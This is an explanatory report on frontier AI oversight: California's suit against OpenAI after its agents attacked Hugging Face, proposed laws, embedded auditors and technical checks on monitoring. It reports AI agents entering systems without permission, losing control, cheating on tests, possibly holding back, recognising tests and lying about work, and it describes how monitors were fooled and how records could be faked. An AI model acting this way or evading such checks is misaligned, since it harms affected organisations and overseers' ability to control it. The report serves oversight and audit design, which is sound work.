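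The complaint makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. One relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The other claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law generally lets the state treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful practice.

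These laws are old and general, so Bonta can use them without showing that an incident meets SB 53's narrow definition or that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. But nobody knows in advance what they require of an AI laboratory. A court would have to decide what counts as unfair testing, perhaps years after the event, and other companies would have to guess how the ruling applied to them.

In the complaint, Bonta asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state counted as one violation, the total would be only $200,000 per defendant. It could be far higher, because courts can count violations in other ways. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court counted individual communications as violations and upheld about $302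 million in penalties. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

An injunction may matter more than the money. Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure test environments. If a judge ordered this in enough detail, OpenAI would have a binding monitoring rule that a court could enforce, which no other frontier laboratory has. The order would not apply to its rivals.

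An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) complained that California's suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

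### California's plan for a common level

Two days after the suit, Newsom published recommendations that would change the state's approach. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards and that companies be required to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

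The governor's statement applies the baseline to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, describes duties for major developers of advanced models. A bill would have to specify which companies it covers. A start-up that adapts another company's model could hardly afford the same continuous testing as OpenAI.

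Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into test procedures. They would have enough access to the models to assess them on an ongoing basis, and they would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would be a large change from SB 813, under which a laboratory can decline to hire a verifier.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other proposals:

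- The state would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that they would not depend on laboratories for work.
- Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days.
- Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.
- Developers would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

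UA.News describes a proposal that would let officials order an emergency shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order when the danger passed. Afterwards, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its guidance.

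This power would be useful in an emergency only if officials learned of the danger in time. In the Hugging Face case, agents attacked for about two and a half days, according to the complaint, so even a 48-hour reporting deadline could have expired near the end of such an attack. Routine monitoring inside the laboratory would be more likely to catch it early.

The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would do this by capping the computing power a company can devote to having AI do AI research. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and is campaigning for the plan, thinks such limits need to be in place within months.

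None of this was law in early December. The legislature was due to return on 7 December, and Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses, so a bill has a good chance, though its details are less certain. In 2024, Newsom himself vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on large developers. SB 813 lost its minimum standard before it reached his desk.

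### What Congress has proposed

A federal law could set one safety standard for every laboratory in the country. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin, Lori Trahan and others introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

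The bill mainly requires developers to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill and sponsored SB 813, praises it for leaving test methods out of the statute, arguing that fixed rules would soon fall behind the technology. The government would license competing verifiers, let them improve their methods, and revoke the licence of any whose work proved unreliable.

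It is right about fixed test methods, but "adequate" alone is a weak common standard. One verifier might accept 80% detection of planted misbehaviour while another wants 95%. Laboratories that could choose between them would have a reason to choose the more lenient one. The power to revoke licences helps only if the government can tell that a verifier was too lenient, preferably before a disaster. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to make companies fix problems early.

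Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal of 7 October is more centralised. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would write the standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in a June essay quoted in the committee analysis of SB 813. He wrote that frontier models should pass mandatory testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of those that fail.

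As of early December, none of these proposals had passed. The Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package, and Wiblin notes that a strong bill would also have to survive a presidential veto.

A federal law could also weaken state rules. The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported in June that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models. States could still have enforced laws of general applicability, so the draft might have blocked much of SB 53 but allowed a suit like Bonta's. Wiblin has heard that Congress is very unlikely to override state laws before the new members take their seats, and he considers a court challenge the bigger danger to California's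 plan.

### How a law can point to a technical standard

Any legislature that wants a common safety level has to decide where to set it. If a statute required monitors to catch 90% of planted misbehaviour, lawmakers would need to amend it every time the tests changed. Models can change several times a year, which is often faster than a legislature can pass new laws.

The usual solution is to split the rules between a statute and a technical standard. The statute sets out who is covered, what they must do in general terms, who enforces the duty and what the penalties are. It also requires companies to follow the standard, which somebody else writes. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference. For monitoring, a statute could require every large developer to "monitor its internal agents in accordance with the standard that the agency publishes". The standard would define a session, set the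 minimum coverage and describe the test. If agents learned to avoid a certain kind of monitor, the agency could revise the standard, and the legal duty would change with it.

A law can refer to a fixed edition of a standard or to whatever edition is current. Many US states give legal force to the National Electrical Code, which a private association revises every three years, but they usually adopt one edition at a time. Electricians can follow the old edition until officials adopt the new one. Ohio's 2018 data protection law, which updates more automatically, gives companies a legal defence after a data breach if their security follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When the framework changes, companies have a year to comply with the new version.

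Automatic updating suits a fast-moving field better, but it raises a legal problem if a private body writes the standard. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. A statute would be open to the same objection if it bound every laboratory to future standards published by SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. A legally safer but slower design would have SAFA draft the standard and a public agency check each version before adopting it.

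The EU uses a softer form of reference. The Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a "harmonised standard". Once it publishes a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal duties it covers. Companies may use other methods if they can show these are good enough. The Code of Practice fills a similar role for general-purpose models until a harmonised standard exists.

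SB 53 only requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry best practice. A company could apparently meet this requirement by explaining that it considered a monitoring standard and decided against it. If a suitable standard existed, a short amendment could require compliance instead. California's November recommendations are a step towards this, since the state's own standards would refer to national and international ones.

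A standard with legal force also has to be public, because companies need to know what the law requires. But a laboratory that knew exactly which misbehaviour the testers would plant could tune its monitor to catch those cases and little else. The statute could therefore require the agency to publish the pass mark and the method, but let the testers keep the test cases secret and replace them regularly.

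## What can outside auditors see and report?

An outside auditor can test only the claims for which a laboratory provides evidence. As of early December 2026, laboratories still negotiated access with each auditor separately, and that access ranged from receiving a copy of a report to working in the laboratory's office.

| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can test | What the auditor still can't tell |
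|---|---|---|
| Public documents, such as safety policies and system cards (the reports that companies publish with their models) | Whether the company has a rule, and whether its statements fit together | Whether the statements are true |
| Queries to a model | What the model can do, and how it behaves in the auditor's own tests | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models |
| Raw traces (complete, unsummarised chains of thought) and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | Whether the model cheats or holds back in a test, and when in training a bad habit appeared | Whether the company picked a fair sample |
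| Code, training data, logs and staff | Whether monitors cover every session, what the training rewarded, and whether staff follow the rules | Anything the company withholds or never recorded |

If a laboratory reports 99.7% monitoring coverage, as in the earlier example, an auditor with only public documents can confirm only that it published the figure. Querying the model doesn't help, because the figure describes the company's systems. With raw traces from a sample of sessions, the auditor could check whether the monitor flagged what it should have. Only the fullest access would let the auditor compare the 99.7% with a separate count, read the code that sends sessions to the monitor, and ask an engineer about the exceptions.

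Unredacted documents are somewhat more useful to auditors than public ones. In 2025, METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic using internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used only the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Reviewers who have only such a document can find a weak argument, but they are unlikely to discover an incident that the company left out.

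Outsiders have queried unreleased models for years. OpenAI has let them test early checkpoints since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception, biology lab work, and hacking. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

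Raw traces help with that last problem, because a model sometimes writes in them that a task might be a test. They also help an auditor interpret a low score, which could mean that the model failed or held back. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, though METR had to take those answers largely on trust.

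### Early assessments inside the laboratories

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is unusual because METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. They also shared raw traces. None of the companies had the right to approve the final text, as the advocacy newsletter secureainow notes in *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*.

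With this access, METR could assess whole companies instead of single models. It concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR thinks regular assessments of this kind are a much more promising way to study misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release.

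Some of the evidence still came only from the companies' own statements. For example, they told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Checking this would require access to the training code and to records of what the training rewarded.

METR had closer access at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent weeks testing the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The result is less alarming because the monitors did not read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had, and that current models would find it very hard to do the same. An auditor who could only query Claude, Anthropic's model, from outside could not have learned this.

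METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had a harder time when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigation was planned as a two-day visit but took six days over three visits. OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps in the data. The researchers had enough material to notice the gaps, but an auditor with a small sample chosen by the company might not have noticed them.

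That same summer, METR and Redwood tried a longer arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each nonprofit sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring system, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the nonprofits have not verified the fixes.

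OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose where it did, so readers can't tell how much is missing. The two nonprofits expect more transparency in future, which seems essential for comparing one laboratory's monitors with another's.

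### Anthropic's terms

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic and give them the same access as an employee. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the negotiations that followed told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published.

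Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said it left control of methods, conclusions and publications to evaluators it already knew, but reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports and that it redacts confidential information as standard practice.

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. They set up three tiers, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

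- Evaluators in the first tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can redact.
- The third tier adds access similar to an employee's. METR is the only evaluator in it.

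Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

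METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models (how their parts fit together). The first two exclusions are easy to defend, but the third is more of a problem for chain-of-thought monitoring, because the architecture determines how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR relied on information about architecture to conclude that each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out. An auditor who can't see the architecture would have to infer this limit from tests or accept the company's statement. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other companies, but tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

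METR's first assessment under the new access ran from 12 August to 29 October, starting a month before Amodei's pledge. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR interviewed staff and saw internal data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

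Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which it could have vetoed, but removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, which it could not veto. This is probably because the October reviewers had only a report, while the November team had seen the research itself. Deeper access will probably lead to heavier redaction, at least while auditors can report only by publishing. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

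METR used its freedom to disagree. In its August report, Anthropic argued that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk from automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic otherwise judges its own thresholds, so a published second opinion from people who have seen the internal data is valuable, even with much of the data redacted.

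### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord. Each assessor has a separate task. Some of the details below come from posts by OpenAI and Apollo quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims:

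1. OpenAI's training did not give models a reason to subvert their developer.
2. Strong tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. A monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

An auditor could hardly test the first of these without training data and records of rewards, or the third without records of internal use. OpenAI will provide code, datasets, the available reasoning traces and intermediate checkpoints. It may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

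METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that the company's tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI concedes that this is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a second, wider assessment of OpenAI's monitors, but had not settled its scope by mid-November.

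Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behaviour, will check whether OpenAI's alignment tests measure what they should. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce staff will see raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI will decide on any request for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

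Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but it will report mainly to OpenAI's staff. The work could make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, and both may explain how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the models that matter most for internal monitoring. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. If Transluce found another unreleased model lying about its work, it could tell OpenAI's board but not the public.

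Another unusual condition Apollo has accepted is that it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI provides an attestation (a formal statement that the fact is true) or Apollo can establish the fact some other way. For example, if an engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off the monitors for a weekend, Apollo would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The condition has a reasonable purpose, since employees can be wrong or pass on rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over evidence that might come only from its staff.

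Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and finally to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so at least some people with authority over the company will see all of it. However, nobody outside OpenAI's structure can settle a dispute.

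### How the terms compare with the September pledge

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with METR, apart from the excluded categories, but OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

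The Slack restriction matters because staff often discuss problems in messages before anybody writes a report. An auditor who reads only finished documents mostly sees what the company has decided to record.

OpenAI responds that there are no agreed standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. The relationships may deepen, and six weeks is a sensible length for a first attempt. But Altman's pledge wasn't to a pilot, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the pledge. He also observes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he regards as an evaluator's main job. Apollo and METR will examine parts of those practices, but his point matters a great deal for a common standard, because an auditor could study alignment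 for four months without learning whether the company monitored all its sessions.

### A scale for comparing audits

Audits that count as "independent" can give very different amounts of confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and others, therefore proposes grading audits on four AI Assurance Levels.

A level 1 audit gives limited assurance. It typically lasts a few weeks, covers one AI system, and relies on a little non-public information and queries to several versions of the model. A level 2 audit gives moderate assurance and takes months or longer. The auditor also examines company practices, reads unredacted safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough), samples training logs, checks records of how the company allocated its computing power, and interviews staff from several departments. The highest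 level is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

None of the cases above fits a level exactly. The Transluce pilot is probably a strong level 1, since it is short and covers one subject but includes raw traces and safety case documents. METR and Redwood's three weeks at OpenAI were also too short for level 2, though the two researchers saw internal code, which level 1 does not require. Apollo's four months are long enough for level 2, but Apollo can speak only to staff OpenAI selects. METR's work at Anthropic comes closest, with eleven weeks of access, interviews and data on computing power, but it concentrated on a single risk rather than auditing the company's practices as a whole.

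The scale would be useful in a common standard because a rule could require a level 2 audit every year. Without something like it, a company that hires an auditor for two weeks can make the same public claim as one that opens its logs for six months. The scale's weakness is that it combines things that don't always go together, such as time, depth and breadth. A monitoring standard would probably have to specify the records it needs, including the number of sessions, as well as the overall level.

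### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors on *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with the evaluator METR, but did not say what he had done wrong, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni recalls being told in his exit call that he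 had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

OpenAI disputes this account. It said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI did not publish details of what the three had done. It said it agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' open letter, which urged it to keep working with outside evaluators and preserve its ability to monitor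 models.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it may have legal reasons not to describe what they did. But even if OpenAI was justified, other employees know that two colleagues say they lost their jobs for talking to auditors, and they don't know where the limit was, so some will presumably say less to Apollo or METR. A clear written rule on what staff may tell an auditor would protect both the company and its employees. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues, with named exceptions, is close to such a rule.

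### Can an auditor be independent of the laboratory?

Auditors' financial ties to the companies they assess are less of a problem here than in ordinary auditing. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, although companies have given it free access and tokens (units of model use). Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot either, and OpenAI will cover only computing costs, equipment and office space. Goodfire's relationship with OpenAI is more complicated, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire reportedly declined.

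The auditors depend on the laboratories for access, though, and that can influence them as much as money. METR and Redwood acknowledged this about their Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided, but they told readers that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This unusually honest disclosure suggests that even careful auditors may soften a report when the company can decide not to invite them back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, similarly told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

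The laboratories also choose their auditors. Each member of Transluce's team needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is necessary, because a person with access to unreleased models could do serious damage. But OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic. One safeguard would be to require the laboratory to explain each rejection to someone outside the company.

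Fear of leaks has led to other proposals. One person told Reuters that the parties had discussed having laboratory employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Observation would make it harder for staff to speak frankly. The ban would protect trade secrets but make a common standard harder to check, because someone who has seen the monitors at both OpenAI and Anthropic can best judge whether the two companies' figures are comparable. Anthropic uses a milder version of the ban, under which its METR team is bound by agreements and doesn't share its work with METR colleagues on other projects.

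In September, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published a proposal calling for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. All of these could go into a standard, which would also make audits easier to compare because auditors would have to report what they could not see. Transluce already plans to do this with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions.

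The small number of auditors also limits what they can check. Anthropic compares its scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about a full audit, but six people could check one well-defined rule, such as whether monitors read every session, particularly if the laboratory's systems kept the count and the checks relied less on trust in its staff.

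Bank examiners also have legal authority. A bank can't refuse to let them in, choose friendlier ones or stop them from telling the regulator what they find. California's new laws provide for approved auditors but don't give them a right of entry. That right, and a regulator to report to, would also give auditors a way around the redaction problem. Anthropic removed METR's best evidence to keep it from rival developers, but it could show the same pages to a public agency bound to secrecy without helping those rivals.

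## Can compliance be proved by technical means?

Technical tools can already show that a laboratory did not alter its records after creating them, and that a monitor read nearly all the sessions in those records. Showing that the records include every session is much harder. The tools are also meant to protect secrets, which could ease the problem METR had at Anthropic, where redactions removed most of its best evidence.

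### Tamper-evident logs

A laboratory has to commit to its records before an auditor chooses which sessions to inspect. Otherwise, if the auditor asks for 300 sessions from last month and the laboratory has time to prepare, it can run the monitor on those 300 overnight and add the results to its files.

It can do so with a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that serves as the file's fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same one. The check works like this:

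1. When a session ends, the laboratory saves a record of it, including what the monitor concluded, and computes the record's fingerprint.
2. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, computes a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this until only one is left. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the final fingerprint its root. The root depends on every record in the log.
3. It gives the root to the auditor or publishes it.
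4. The auditor picks sessions at random.
5. The laboratory hands over those records and the few other fingerprints needed to recompute the root. If the roots match, these are the records it committed to.

In a log of a million sessions, each check needs only about 20 extra fingerprints, or 640 bytes, and the auditor doesn't see the other sessions.

A tamper-evident log of an AI agent's actions can be kept with little overhead. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log that records every action an agent takes, adding about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action. Publishing the log's root hashes on a public blockchain, where anybody can check them, cost $2.30 per 100,000 actions. The log exposed every edit, deletion and reordering in the paper's tests, which mostly used artificial workloads. It also encrypts each action with a separate key, so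 a company can show an auditor selected records without revealing the rest.

The method is also mature. Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to detect fraudulent website certificates, and *Right to History* (2026) notes that these logs cover billions of certificates.

Bindschaedler and colleagues left the chain of thought out of their log. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private or proprietary material, and that model providers may forbid customers to record it. But a laboratory doesn't need permission to record its own models, and it could encrypt anything private. A standard for chain-of-thought monitoring would have to require that the log include the reasoning, because otherwise the auditor couldn't tell what the monitor had read.

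### How many sessions to check

Once the laboratory has committed to its log, the auditor can draw a sample. Let *f* be the share of logged sessions that no monitor read. A randomly chosen session was monitored with probability 1 − *f*, and all *n* sessions in a sample were monitored with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one unmonitored session is therefore:

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

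If 1% of sessions went unread, a sample of 299 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The size of the log hardly matters, so 299 is enough whether the log holds ten thousand sessions or ten million. If only 0.1% went unread, the sample would need 2,995 sessions to have the same chance of including one.

An auditor who fails laboratories for a single miss could reject one that meets the standard. If the standard requires 99% coverage, a laboratory that truthfully reports 99.7% still has a 59% chance of at least one miss in a sample of 299 sessions. A fairer test would draw 1,050 sessions and allow up to five misses. A laboratory with 99% coverage or less would pass at most 5% of the time, while one with 99.7% would pass about 90% of the time.

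A simple random sample can miss a gap in monitoring that is concentrated in one place. For example, if a laboratory switched off monitoring for a secret project that accounted for 2,000 of its million sessions, a sample of 299 sessions would catch this only 45% of the time. The auditor could reduce this risk by drawing a separate sample from each project. Sampling is also a poor way to find misbehaviour. If agents tried to escape in five of the million sessions, the sample would almost certainly include none of them, so detecting such attempts still depends on the monitor.

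### Re-running sampled work

A laboratory could log that a monitor checked a session and found nothing wrong when it had actually run a much cheaper monitor, or none at all. The auditor can test for this by re-running the monitor on the same session and comparing the results. Doing this for 299 sessions out of a million would add about 0.03% to the cost of monitoring, if those sessions are of typical length.

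The main difficulty is that the same model often gives different answers to the same input. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order changes with how busy the system is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always pick its most likely next word.

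Models usually choose each token (a word or part of a word) using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the laboratory records the seed, an auditor can reproduce nearly all the choices. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect that somebody had swapped in a heavily compressed version of the model. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when the laboratory and the auditor used different chips. The main comparisons used models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, which are probably far smaller than the best current ones.

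Recording seeds is particularly useful for chain-of-thought monitoring because it helps detect whether a laboratory replaced an embarrassing chain of thought with a harmless one before logging it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an invented text would pass some other checks, which compare only a model's internal activity as it processes a text. But the invented text would be unlikely to match the choices that the recorded seed produces.

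Re-running a model to check a laboratory's outputs may soon become simpler. *Vosti* (2026) describes a system that gives exactly the same output every time for the same input, at speeds comparable to commercial systems when most of the work is generating text. An auditor could then require the two outputs to match exactly, but would still need a copy of the model and a computer that the laboratory can't tamper with.

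### Secure hardware

That computer could be inside the laboratory if it had the right kind of processor. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operating system can't read or change. Intel, AMD and Arm all have versions (*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, 2026). In a process called remote attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of software as it loads and signs a report of that fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report could prove, for example, that a laboratory's server had loaded version 12 of an approved monitor and not a weaker substitute.

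*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this idea to safety tests. The laboratory's model and the auditor's test questions both go into the sealed area. The test runs there and produces a signed result, without giving the auditor the model or showing the laboratory the questions. This would suit a monitoring standard well, because testers could hide their examples of planted misbehaviour from the laboratory whose monitor they were testing.

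Attestation proves which software the machine loaded, but not that the software is adequate or that the laboratory sent every session to it. It also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the chip's defences, which a laboratory can try to defeat because it has physical access to its own machines. In 2024, researchers defeated AMD's protections with about $10 of equipment in an attack called BadRAM, which AMD has since addressed. Secure hardware can therefore provide good evidence that a company hasn't broken the standard through carelessness, but weaker evidence that it hasn't deliberately cheated.

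### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the secret data used in it, and it relies on mathematics rather than trust in a chip. A laboratory could use one to prove to an auditor that its monitor raised no alarm on a session with a certain fingerprint, without revealing the monitor or the session.

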